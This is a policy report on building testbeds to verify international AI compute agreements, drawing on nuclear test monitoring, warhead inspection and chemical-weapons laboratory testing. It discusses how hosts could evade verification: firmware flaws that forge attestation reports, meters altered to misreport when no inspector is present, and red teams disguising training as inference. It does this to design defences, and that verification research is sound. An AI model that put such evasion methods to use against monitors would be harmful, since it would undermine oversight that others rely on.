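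The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, could close this route. It would allow controls on remote use that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Senator McCormick's office (2025) describes a Senate version aimed at people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

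These rules would complicate the adversarial grand challenge. IFP wants each team to be free to share its cluster with other groups. If a team shared its machines with a foreign partner, the organisers would need to know whether the partner planned to visit, log in or take parts away. They could approve visits and logins in advance for most researchers and require a separate legal check for taking parts away.

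### A cluster open to tampering cannot protect real weights

Someone who can change an accelerator's firmware may be able to copy whatever the accelerator loads, and someone who can open the case can leave behind a device that copies the next user's data. Sealed cases, locked firmware and a short list of vetted staff would reduce these risks, but they would also prevent most of the research. Alternating between open and secure weeks would not solve the problem, because altered firmware can survive wiping the working memory.

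The consortium would do better to keep two separate sites, one open and one secure. DOE already uses different machines for open, controlled and classified work. IFP wants defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. Servers could move from the secure site to the open one after their owners removed the disks and other storage, but should never move back.

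The open site would seldom need secret weights. Researchers can test memory wipes without any model, and can use freely available models for recomputation and most power measurements. Secret weights matter more when a company wants to know whether a tap would slow its newest model, or whether a meter would reveal how it trains. The company could run those tests in its own building, using devices that had survived attacks at the open site. It would give the researchers only the agreed measurements, perhaps through software like OpenMined's.

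That arrangement requires some trust in the company, which could alter the measurements before sending them. Relying on that trust is tolerable in a study of slowdown, where the company has little to gain from hiding a problem that would affect its own work, but not in a test of whether the company could cheat.

### Donors, flaws and working data centres

Researchers may discover a chipmaker's mistake using hardware it donated. Even without a formal veto, the chipmaker could respond by delaying technical help, taking back the machines or declining to replace them when the next generation arrives. It could also influence the result earlier by sending unusually well-tested boards.

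Donated hardware under AIVEC should be an outright gift, not a loan that the donor can end with 30 days' notice. The consortium could also buy a few servers through ordinary dealers and compare them with the donated ones. Two servers at $300,000 each would add about 5 per cent to the $11.6 million sample budget. Donors should have no vote on which flaws researchers look for or when they publish. But donors need early notice of any flaws found, because only the chipmaker can repair most firmware.

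The length of that notice matters when working data centres use the same chip. Suppose operators install a repair on half of the remaining vulnerable servers each month, and a hostile group has a 3 per cent chance of finding the flaw independently each month. Three months after the repair becomes available, one server in eight is still vulnerable, and there is about a 9 per cent chance that a hostile group has found the flaw since then. After a year, almost every server has been repaired, but that chance has risen to about 31 per cent, so most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first few months.

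If the flaw is in the silicon and no update can remove it, delaying disclosure helps much less. Operators may still need time to isolate the affected machines or turn off a feature, but after that, secrecy mainly protects the chipmaker's sales and anyone already exploiting the flaw.

In verification, unlike ordinary computer security, the owner of the hardware may not want a flaw repaired. A bank repairs its servers to protect itself from attack, but a host that plans to forge attestation reports would rather keep the flaw. An inspector must therefore check that the host has installed the repair, using evidence that can't be forged using the flaw. Under a reciprocal agreement, a private warning to inspectors would also reach potential cheats, because each party is both inspector and host. The parties should agree in advance on other evidence, such as recomputation, that they can use until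 the repair is in place.

### A firmware flaw from discovery to publication

Suppose a chipmaker gives AIVEC two racks worth $6 million, and a five-person nonprofit team spends ten weeks attacking the racks' attestation system. The team finds that an accelerator will accept an old version of its firmware if someone loads it at a particular moment during a restart. The old version lets the team run an unapproved program while the chip signs a report listing only approved software. About 500,000 accelerators in working data centres have the same weakness.

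The team tells AIVEC, the chipmaker and the government partner about the flaw on the same day, so that none of them gets a head start. The chipmaker asks for time to write a fix. The government partner wants the flaw kept secret indefinitely, on the grounds that federal agencies use the affected chips and an intelligence service believes a rival's data centres do too.

On terms like those at NERSC, the team could publish after 14 days, before any repair existed, which would endanger working data centres. The laboratory could end the team's access a month later. In a classified facility, secrecy rules could instead keep the result hidden for years, which would leave future inspectors relying on reports that one government knew how to forge.

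Suppose AIVEC had agreed on a better procedure before accepting the racks, as Lucid has agreed on publication terms with its host institute. The chipmaker would get 60 days to produce a repair, and the team would publish 30 days later. Anyone who wanted a longer delay would have to give a specific reason and an end date to a small panel. The panel would include neither the donor nor the government, because CAISI and industry would lead AIVEC together under IFP's plan, and both could have reasons to prefer that the findings not be published.

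The panel accepts the argument about federal computers because the agencies can name the machines and say when they will finish repairing them. It rejects the argument about the rival's data centres. That reason has no natural end date, and if AIVEC accepted it, other governments would have good grounds to treat the testbed as a source of spying tools.

Accepting that argument would also weaken every clean result. In the earlier example, a clean report from a team that finds nine flaws in ten cut the chance of a hidden flaw in a tap from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent. If Chinese officials believed that the organisers would suppress half of all such discoveries, the same report would lower the chance only to

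(0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) ≈ 12 per cent.

On day 60, the chipmaker releases an update that blocks the old firmware. AIVEC issues a short public warning the same day, naming the affected versions but not the method. No agreement depends on these attestation reports yet, so an earlier warning would mostly have helped attackers. The panel gives the agencies until day 150. The team then publishes the full method, with about 62,500 accelerators still vulnerable at the repair rate assumed earlier.

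The government might still use its legal powers to stop publication. AIVEC can't exempt itself from those powers by contract, but it can promise to publish the number of findings it is withholding and the age of each, unless the law forbids that too. Foreign governments would then at least know that the public record was incomplete.

The racks belong to AIVEC, so the chipmaker can't take them back. The team installs the update and tries the old firmware again. If it still loads, the chipmaker gets another 60 days.

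## What nuclear test monitoring shows about testing with a rival

Rival governments have developed verification tools together before, when the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to monitor each other's underground nuclear tests. Over about three decades, American researchers working alone tested a way of cheating (Project Vela), scientists from dozens of countries practised exchanging data, a US nonprofit put instruments near a Soviet test site, and the two governments measured each other's explosions (the Joint Verification Experiment). Amodo names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as inspirations for work on AI.

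An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. Monitors must detect the waves, decide whether a bomb or an earthquake caused them, and sometimes estimate the bomb's yield in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The waves usually differ because a bomb pushes outward about equally in all directions, while an earthquake comes from two blocks of rock slipping past each other. In 1959 scientists were unsure how well they could tell small explosions from earthquakes, and this doubt led to the 1963 dispute over inspections.

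### Project Vela and the muffled bomb

The US Defense Department started Vela on 2 September 1959, four years before the first test-ban treaty, and gave the work to the agency now called DARPA. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), Vela's goals were to detect smaller explosions, distinguish them from earthquakes and develop methods for on-site inspection. Vela spent $202 million on seismology before 1970. The whole field had received about $0.7 million a year before 1960, according to IRIS, a US seismology consortium.

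Part of the money paid for a worldwide network of identical seismographs, so that scientists could directly compare readings from different countries. *Seismograph diplomacy* traces the network to meetings in Geneva in 1958 and 1959, where experts from East and West failed to agree on how small an explosion seismographs could detect, partly because each side's scientific arguments served its political aims. The United States went ahead without the Soviet Union. By 1964 it had given away 75 stations, and *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* puts the peak at about 115 stations, mostly in non-communist countries. The Americans presented the network as basic science and did not fully disclose its surveillance purpose to the host countries. Organisers of an AI testbed who hope for foreign partners would need to be open with them about its full purpose.

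Vela also tested the most worrying way to cheat, which seismologists call decoupling. When a bomb explodes in a tightly packed hole, it crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls, the rock springs back without breaking, and the waves are much weaker.

On 22 October 1964 the United States exploded a 5.3-kiloton device called Salmon about 830 metres down in a salt formation in Mississippi, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site* (2022). The blast left a cavity, and on 3 December 1966 engineers set off a second device, the 0.38-kiloton Sterling, which hung inside it. Reynolds Electrical and Engineering Co.'s *Project Sterling. Project manager's report* lists three purposes: to measure how much the cavity muffled waves of different frequencies, to check earlier calculations, and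 to find out what practical problems a country would face in reusing a cavity.

The calculations had overestimated how well a cavity would hide a test. Some theorists had expected it to weaken low-frequency waves by a factor of 200 or more. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, gives the measured factor as about 70. If the strength of the waves is proportional to yield, a fully muffled one-kiloton bomb would look like an unmuffled explosion of about 14 tons, rather than the 5 tons or less those theorists had expected.

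In the same experiment, the cavity weakened waves at 20 vibrations a second by a factor of only about 7. A cavity would therefore be less effective at hiding an explosion from instruments that recorded high frequencies, but stations outside the Soviet Union might not pick up high-frequency waves from small explosions. This gave the Americans a technical reason to ask for stations on Soviet soil.

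Salmon and Sterling helped to show what cheating would cost as well. The radius of the cavity needed in salt, in metres, is roughly

r = 25 × Y^(1/3),

where Y is the yield in kilotons. To hide five kilotons, a country would need a cavity about 86 metres across. Blasting it out would take a bomb of about 70 kilotons, which everyone would notice. Dissolving the salt with water could take up to a year and would produce enormous amounts of brine. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nobody could credibly hide a test above ten kilotons this way. President Kennedy had wanted a figure of this kind in 1963, but the experiment came too late for him.

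Vela is a strong precedent for letting a national testbed study evasion before rivals are ready to join. Its two explosions corrected the theory, showed what disguising a test would take and suggested a way to detect a disguised one. The *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification* conference abstract says that research under the programme provided the technical basis for all US test-ban negotiations. Better instruments would have helped, however. Those that recorded the Salmon explosion gave no reliable data above 20 vibrations a second, and in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment was still suggesting a better experiment to reduce the uncertainty.

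The Soviet Union also measured this effect, setting off one explosion in a salt dome at Azgir in December 1971 and a second in March 1976, according to *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt*. Each country thus paid for its own evidence about evasion, much as two countries with twin AI testbeds would.

### Exchanging data before there was a treaty

In 1976 the multilateral forum in Geneva that preceded today's Conference on Disarmament set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members, mostly seismologists, were asked to work out how countries could share data to help verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. No such ban existed, and the group did not have to decide whether there should be one.

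The group held its first full technical test in 1984. Stations used the weather services' existing network to send summary figures for each event, such as when the waves arrived and how strong they were. The Conference on Disarmament reported that this was the first such test to make regular use of that network. The exercise tested the message format, the schedule, and the procedures at the centres that would combine the data.

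The second test, from 22 April to 9 June 1991, involved 34 countries and added waveforms, the full recordings of how the ground moved. Its main purpose, according to the Conference on Disarmament, was to check whether stations could quickly send data to experimental international centres, and whether the centres could process the data and return the results. Britain contributed readings from its station at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, according to Hansard (1992). A third test began full operation in January 1995.

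The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, signed in 1996, calls for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations (NSF 1996). Its negotiators could draw on a monitoring system that engineers had already tried out, although its first test came eight years after work began and the treaty came after twenty.

Governments could start an AI version of this exercise without shipping any hardware. Laboratories in several countries could run the same freely available model, exchange power readings, batch sizes and recomputation results in a common format, and count how often honest runs disagreed. This approach would avoid most of the export-control problems of a joint site.

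Data centre meter readings would be easier to fake than seismic data, though. Many stations record the same earthquake, so a country that altered its readings would risk contradicting its neighbours' readings. But usually only a data centre's owner can see what its meters record. Participants could therefore use a data exchange to develop common methods and measure accidental errors, but not to show that they were honest.

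### A nonprofit goes first

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, moved much faster. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The first was in place in Kazakhstan six weeks later, on 9 July (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, 1987). NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimates its first-year costs at $2.4 million. The main American funding came from private foundations.

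The permanent stations had instruments at the bottom of holes up to 100 metres deep, away from wind and other surface noise. The instruments took 250 readings a second, fast enough to capture the high frequencies that a cavity muffles least. Soviet staff would live at the stations, and American scientists would visit from a nearby headquarters.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* (1986) noted that there were at first no nuclear explosions to record because the Soviet Union had suspended testing. The scientists instead measured background noise and how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock. Western researchers had previously depended on Soviet publications or on distant stations in Iran, Afghanistan and India, according to a grant summary on Grantome.

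The Soviet side also set off chemical explosions of known size near the test site. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded one of only 10 tons, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived during the recording. If muffling weakens the waves by the factor of 70 found in Mississippi, a fully muffled nuclear test of about 0.7 kilotons might produce low-frequency waves of very roughly the same strength. Detecting such a signal is easier than proving that a bomb caused it. The Office of Technology Assessment also found that experts still disagreed about how far results from Kazakhstan would apply elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

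Unlike NRDC, its Soviet partner was not independent of its own government. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986) endorsed the project on the day the first station opened, and told the party's propaganda department to publicise it through a newspaper interview and a television report from a station. Soviet leaders evidently saw both public-relations and scientific benefits in the project.

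The US government was less welcoming and would let Soviet scientists visit the proposed American station sites only if they also watched a US nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring system, according to NRDC. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the government also restricted the visits because the scientists did not represent the Soviet government. NRDC went ahead with the American stations without the visits.

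In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop funding US tests above one kiloton for a year, if the Soviet Union also refrained and accepted monitoring. Congress dropped the measure before a summit that autumn. NRDC says its project led to the vote, but it has an obvious interest in claiming the credit. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, credits it with helping to break the deadlock in the official talks. The timing fits, since Moscow proposed official joint measurements in July 1987, a year after the first station opened, but the broader thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev probably mattered at least as much.

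For AI, a nonprofit could begin by putting power meters on one university cluster in each country. The cost would be modest, and neither government would have to endorse a treaty. The NRDC case suggests that such a group can act before diplomats agree but still needs permission from the host country's leaders and visas from its own government.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The official dispute was over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries said they would respect the limit, but neither had ratified the treaty. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

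Much of the disagreement came from geology. Seismologists convert the magnitude of the waves, m, into a yield with a formula of the form

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y,

where a depends on the rock at the test site. They had worked out the relationship mainly from American and French explosions and adjusted it for Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits waves better, so its value of a is higher. If the difference is Δ and analysts ignore it, they overestimate every yield by a factor of 10^(Δ/b). With illustrative values of 0.3 for Δ and 0.75 for b, a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like one of about 250.

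Besides this bias, the yield estimates had random errors, which the Office of Technology Assessment expresses as an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true yield will lie between half and twice the estimate 95 times in 100.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Likely range for an estimate of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Routine seismic estimates of Soviet tests | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Seismic estimates with newer methods added | 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
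| Seismic estimates at the calibrated Nevada site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| CORRTEX, above 50 kilotons | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

Random error hides cheating less well than the widest range suggests. Suppose a country exploded 225-kiloton bombs, and analysts had corrected the bias but still had an uncertainty factor of 2. Each bomb would have about a one-in-eight chance of appearing within the limit, and the chance of three in a row doing so would be about one in 500. Bias is more damaging because it pushes all the estimates the same way, like the shared errors of power meters in a large data centre.

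Before the United States and the Soviet Union had run any joint explosion, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet test record was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. It found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central yield estimates above the limit, depending on the method. About the same number of American tests did when analysts used the same methods.

The United States nevertheless wanted direct measurements with CORRTEX, a method in which engineers drill a second hole beside the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the working part shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements, which did not require foreign staff at the test site for every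 explosion.

Under the treaty, the two sides would share geological data and the yields of some calibration explosions only after ratification, and neither would have an independent way to check the yields the other reported. American opponents would not ratify without better measurements, which depended partly on ratification.

To resolve their disagreement, the two governments agreed in December 1987 to hold the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, using either method. If the measurements proved accurate, both methods would become part of the treaties' verification systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Teams visited each other's sites in January 1988. On 17 August Soviet scientists helped measure an explosion in Nevada, and on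 14 September American scientists did the same in Kazakhstan.

According to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the experiment was meant to help the two sides agree on verification measures so they could ratify the treaties. They later negotiated a new verification protocol for the 1974 treaty and ratified the treaty on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the ratification to the experiment's success.

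The Joint Verification Experiment gave the American and Soviet governments measurements that their own experts had made on the other's territory, so neither had to accept its rival's figures. But it took place because relations had already improved. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. The center also says that later cooperation between the two countries' weapons scientists began with the experiment.

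This history supports parts of both the national and the joint plans for AI testbeds. The Americans had studied seismic monitoring for 29 years before they took part in the joint measurements, and could hardly have designed them without that work. But more national research would not have settled the dispute over Soviet yields, because that required information about Soviet rock and about an explosion whose size both sides accepted.

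The equivalent for AI would be a joint calibration. Each country would run jobs of known size on its own accelerators while both sides' meters estimated the amount of computing. If a single estimate had a typical random error of 10 per cent, about 400 jobs would be enough to measure the average bias to within 1 per cent. At ten minutes a job, that would take less than three days. The negotiators of 1987 had only one or two explosions at each site to work with.

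### How far the comparison with AI holds

Data from nuclear tests stay useful for decades because the physics of explosions does not change. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) still used data from the 1966 Sterling explosion to calculate how large a cavity a cheat would need. Calibrations for AI accelerators go out of date far sooner. A new generation of chips appears about every two years, so if AI researchers took 29 years to move from national research to joint tests, about 14 generations would pass. The researchers would have to start joint calibration early and repeat it often, and the agreed test procedure would be more valuable than any one set of results.

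Some AI tools depend on more stable facts. Location checks, for example, rely on the speed of light. Memory wipes depend on less stable ones, because a faster processor might recalculate the missing numbers in time. The comparison with nuclear test monitoring is weakest for methods that infer a workload from its power use, since chips and the programs they run both keep changing.

Disguise is also easier to practise in software. A country that dug a cavity to muffle a secret nuclear test could not be sure it would work until the bomb exploded, and a failure might expose the test. A dishonest data-centre operator can buy the same model of power meter that inspectors use, try many disguises in private and install the best one on every server overnight. Researchers can try just as many on a testbed and publish the ones that work, which Vela could not do with nuclear bombs. But operators and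 inspectors will keep improving their methods after the agreement starts, so the results would show only what worked at the time of testing.

Another advantage of seismic monitoring was that seismic waves cross borders, so American scientists could improve their monitoring for decades without asking the Soviet Union for access. In July 1985, for example, an array of instruments in Norway clearly recorded a 0.25-kiloton Soviet explosion from 3,800 kilometres away. With AI, the host usually has to let the inspector's devices in before they can collect anything useful about what its chips are computing, which is a reason to involve the other side earlier than the seismologists did.

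These four cases also include no example of rivals attacking instruments together, as the joint proposal would require. The United States studied how to fool the instruments in Salmon and Sterling, and the Soviet Union did so separately at Azgir. The two governments calibrated instruments together in the Joint Verification Experiment, but both wanted accurate measurements and neither was trying to hide an explosion. The United States and China would follow these precedents more closely if they measured honest jobs jointly, attacked the meters separately, and then exchanged the attacks they were willing to reveal.

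## What warhead and chemical inspection show about devices both sides must trust

Even after a joint calibration, the United States and China would have to agree on the actual power meter or network tap that goes into a data centre. The host must be sure that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that it reports accurately. If American engineers build a tap and send it to Beijing, Chinese officials may suspect a hidden transmitter and want to take the tap apart in private. The Americans then can't be sure that the tap is unchanged. If they re-examine it in private, the Chinese suspicion returns, because whoever handles the device last could have altered it.

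Nuclear engineers divide this problem into two checks. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White 2012) defines certification as the host's check that a device will not release sensitive information, and authentication as the inspector's check that the results properly reflect the object inside. A tap that always reported "compliant" would leak nothing, so a host could certify it, but it would be useless to an inspector. The UK government uses "authentication" more broadly, to mean both sides' approval of the equipment, so negotiators would first have to agree on terms.

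### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, worked on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. Inspectors could not use their normal instruments, because the raw readings might have revealed how the weapons worked. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the partners first looked for a measurement that could not expose any secret. When they found none, they turned to information barriers, which show only the kind of answer the partners had agreed to reveal.

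US engineers demonstrated their prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. It checked whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether there was less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as in weapons, and whether the mass was above an agreed minimum. One detector recorded gamma rays, whose energies reveal the isotopes, and another counted neutrons to help estimate the mass. Computers inside shielded boxes compared the results with the thresholds and lit a red or green light for each check. If anything irregular happened, a switch cut the power.

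White describes three later systems that used the same approach.

| System | Built by | Questions | Host's certification | Inspector's authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trilateral prototype, 1999 | United States | 3 | No | No |
| US–Russian demonstration, 2000 | United States | 6 | Yes, for a US site | Documents prepared as if for a Russian check |
| Commercial-parts system, 2005–2008 | United States | 3 | None reported | Harder because of the commercial parts |
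| AVNG, 2009 | Russia, from a joint design | 3 | Yes, for a Russian site | Features included to help |

The demonstration in August 2000 is good evidence that an information barrier can protect secrets well enough to satisfy a host. With a Russian delegation present, the Americans measured a component of a real US nuclear weapon and got results for all six questions in about an hour. But White does not report that a foreign team completed an authentication of any of the four systems, so the engineers had not shown that a rival would trust the results the lights displayed.

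In 2002 the partners' working group nevertheless reported that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent IAEA inspections. This was a reasonable judgement about the measurements, but the group had not settled how to authenticate the equipment or what to do if a container failed. It had considered having the IAEA build the system and the two states review it, but the review might have taken 18 months. The group preferred that the states build several copies. The IAEA would take some away to examine and keep the rest under seal until it needed them.

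#### Why nobody used the equipment

Politics ended the project before the parties had to resolve these questions. Shea (2001) notes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had called on the three partners to "complete and implement" it. By November 2001 Russia and the United States had almost agreed on a model contract with the IAEA. But the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested, and a separate US–Russian plutonium agreement had drawn attention away. The Americans also wanted to submit whole weapon cores for inspection, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. In 2002 the partners declared the work a success and ended the project.

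Two of the group's decisions would still help AI negotiators. One was to choose a claim that the equipment could check. The partners would accept secret forms of plutonium without trying to prove that the material came from warheads. An AI agreement could similarly start with the claim that certain servers ran only declared jobs, and leave the purpose of those jobs for later.

The group also treated a diversion of about 1 per cent of the stock as potentially strategic and planned its sampling around that figure, although it never formally adopted it. If ten of 1,000 containers were fakes, inspectors would have to measure about 260 at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. Engineers can't calculate such a sample for AI hardware until governments say how many misused accelerators would worry them.

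### Britain, Norway and a warhead that wasn't one

In 2007 Britain and Norway began working together on how to verify warhead dismantlement. Hoibraten (2011) calls this the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Britain could not legally teach Norway how to make a bomb, so the partners invented two countries and a treaty. In exercises in Norway, the Norwegians played Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and the British played the inspectors from Luvania. The inspectors made a familiarisation visit in 2008 and monitored the dismantling of a mock warhead in 2009.

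The teams swapped roles in December 2010 at a British nuclear weapons site. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how they had built the warhead containers. The Norwegians therefore couldn't judge how easily someone might defeat the seals or fool the radiation detector. Fire and explosives rules also left them less time. They left with an incomplete understanding of the site, although neither team was trying to cheat.

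Inspectors in a data centre would have the same difficulty if the host withheld the wiring plan, because they could not tell whether a cable bypassed the taps. But access should be easier to arrange than in a weapons plant. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that people walking through a data centre would mostly see the layout, machines and connections they came to check. The host could make the visit even less sensitive by keeping military equipment in another building.

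#### An information barrier designed by both sides

The British and Norwegian teams also designed an information barrier together. It was a portable, battery-powered instrument that checked only whether the proportion of plutonium-239 was high enough for a weapon. Because Norway was involved, the designers could not use weapon secrets, so they could plan to publish the details.

The teams first tested the instrument on substitute materials. In 2012 they measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European nuclear inspectors present, and then had to modify the instrument to make its results more accurate. They tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised plutonium samples in 2014. They also wrote two versions of the software to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One used a high-level language, which is easier to read but requires the inspector to trust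 the compiler, the program that translates it into machine instructions. The other used assembly code, which is much closer to machine instructions but harder to follow.

Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the result is a research tool and would be challenging to use in a real inspection. They think joint design can help build confidence, but warn that people who get to know each other may mistake trust in their colleagues for confidence in the evidence. A joint AI testbed could reduce that risk by regularly bringing in attackers who have not worked with the other side.

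VERTIC, a verification nonprofit, attended the founding talks in 2007, and Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe it as an independent observer. Its director presented observations alongside the two governments' representatives in May 2009, according to the programme in *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009). VERTIC later published what the EastWest Institute (2010) calls an independent account of the project. An observer at an AI testbed could likewise record what each team asked for and what the other refused, details that both governments might prefer not to publish. The observer should have its own funding so that neither government can end its work by withdrawing money.

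#### Four countries, still no rivals

In 2015 the United States and Sweden joined Britain and Norway in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reported that the partnership's first large exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place at a former British air force weapons base. According to the Quad, the teams practised tracking a weapon in storage and transport, admitting inspectors to sensitive areas, and checking that the host had declared everything on the site. Smartt's *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* describes a plan to use items that resembled weapons without revealing how to make one.

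Norway's nuclear safety authority, DSA (2024), describes a later exercise with about 40 participants at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Earlier exercises had concentrated on individual inspections, but this one added continuous monitoring of a simulated weapons plant. Continuous monitoring is closer to what taps and meters would do in a data centre, and it gives the host far more time alone with the equipment.

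The Quad's members are friendly countries with little reason to deceive one another. Their exercises are good models for training inspectors and finding gaps in procedures. The Trilateral Initiative and the Russian-built AVNG provide more relevant evidence about rivals.

### How chemists test one another

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, needs laboratories to analyse the samples its inspectors collect. It makes these laboratories easier to trust by testing how well each one performs. Any member state's laboratory can apply for designation, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

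The organisers send every laboratory the same kind of test samples without saying which chemicals they contain. Swissinfo describes one round in which 19 institutes had two weeks to identify every chemical relevant to the treaty. In another, the OPCW's laboratory prepared the samples and a Chinese military laboratory graded the reports, including one from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that 19 of the 22 participants earned an A, two a B and one a C.

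To remain designated for environmental samples, a laboratory must take a test at least once in most calendar years and earn three As, or two As and a B, in its latest three tests. If it fails, the OPCW may suspend it or withdraw its designation, and either way stops sending it real samples. For biomedical samples, Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons* quotes the head of an Australian team as saying that a laboratory loses its status if it fails any later test.

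The OPCW enforces the rules. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, including two each in the United States, Russia and China, and one in Iran. Four were under suspension in March 2026. Exactly four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had a C or D among their latest three published grades. All the Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories had straight As. It is hard to dismiss the list as a Western tool when the OPCW has suspended laboratories in countries friendly to the West and passed those of its rivals.

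### A blind test for AI verification

AI researchers could copy much of this. Testbed operators would run three kinds of job: genuine inference, openly declared training, and training that a red team had disguised as inference. They would record each job's power draw and network traffic, remove the labels, and send identical files to laboratories in several countries. Each laboratory would have two weeks to say which files came from disguised training and how much computing that training used. A laboratory in a rival country would grade the answers, and the organisers would publish the files, answers and grades.

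Suppose each round has 20 files, and a laboratory needs at least 18 correct answers to pass. A laboratory that guessed at random would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. But a method that was right 90 per cent of the time would pass 68 per cent of rounds, so a single pass would not distinguish it from a much better method. If the laboratory had to pass three rounds in a row, the 90 per cent method would succeed only 31 per cent of the time, while a 99 per cent method would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The organisers should also set a separate limit on false alarms, and sometimes send a batch with no cheating in it. The red team would need to invent new disguises for every round, using the laboratories' latest published methods.

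A laboratory that passes these tests could still lie about a real case to protect a friendly government. The OPCW's handling of real samples suggests a defence. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from Lawrence Livermore, explains that a designated laboratory would receive three unmarked containers: the real sample, a control and a blank. In an AI version, organisers could mix a suspicious file from a real data centre with three others known to contain hidden training. If the suspicious file also contained hidden training, a laboratory trying to protect the government would have only a one in four chance of clearing the right file, and clearing all four would expose the laboratory immediately. This works only if the files don't reveal where they came from, so the organisers would have to match cluster size and chip type.

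An inspector could detect an altered meter inside a data centre, which a blind test of files would not reveal, by connecting her own electric heater to the monitored circuit and setting its power draw to a level only she knew. If the meter's reading did not rise by the same amount, she would have caught a fault or a fraud without opening the meter. The host could defeat this test by altering the meter to give false readings only when no inspector was present, so she would need to be able to repeat the test remotely at random times, with a heater that the host could not tamper with.

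### Which methods carry over to AI hardware

If one side is to dismantle some devices and install others, as in the earlier example of 20 taps, neither side should be able to control which ones are dismantled. After the taps have arrived and both sides have sealed them, each side could write a number from 1 to 20 and put it in an envelope. They would open the envelopes together, add the numbers, subtract 20 if the total was higher than 20, and dismantle the tap with the resulting number. As long as one side chose at random, every tap would be equally likely to be picked. They could repeat the draw until they had picked enough taps.

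The two sides would also need a sealed stock of spares. White reports an 82.5 per cent chance that the commercial-parts system would run for ten years without needing a new component. If taps were that reliable, a data centre with 100,000 of them would still need about five replacements a day. Each would have to come from the sealed stock, because the last person to handle any other spare could have altered it.

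Random selection protects against tampering with a few copies but not against a design flaw that all the copies share. To guard against a shared flaw, both sides need to understand the design, and White notes that simple, open systems are generally easier to certify and authenticate. A passive fibre splitter is an excellent candidate. A tap that computes hashes is harder to check, but one built on a small reprogrammable chip with published code might be manageable.

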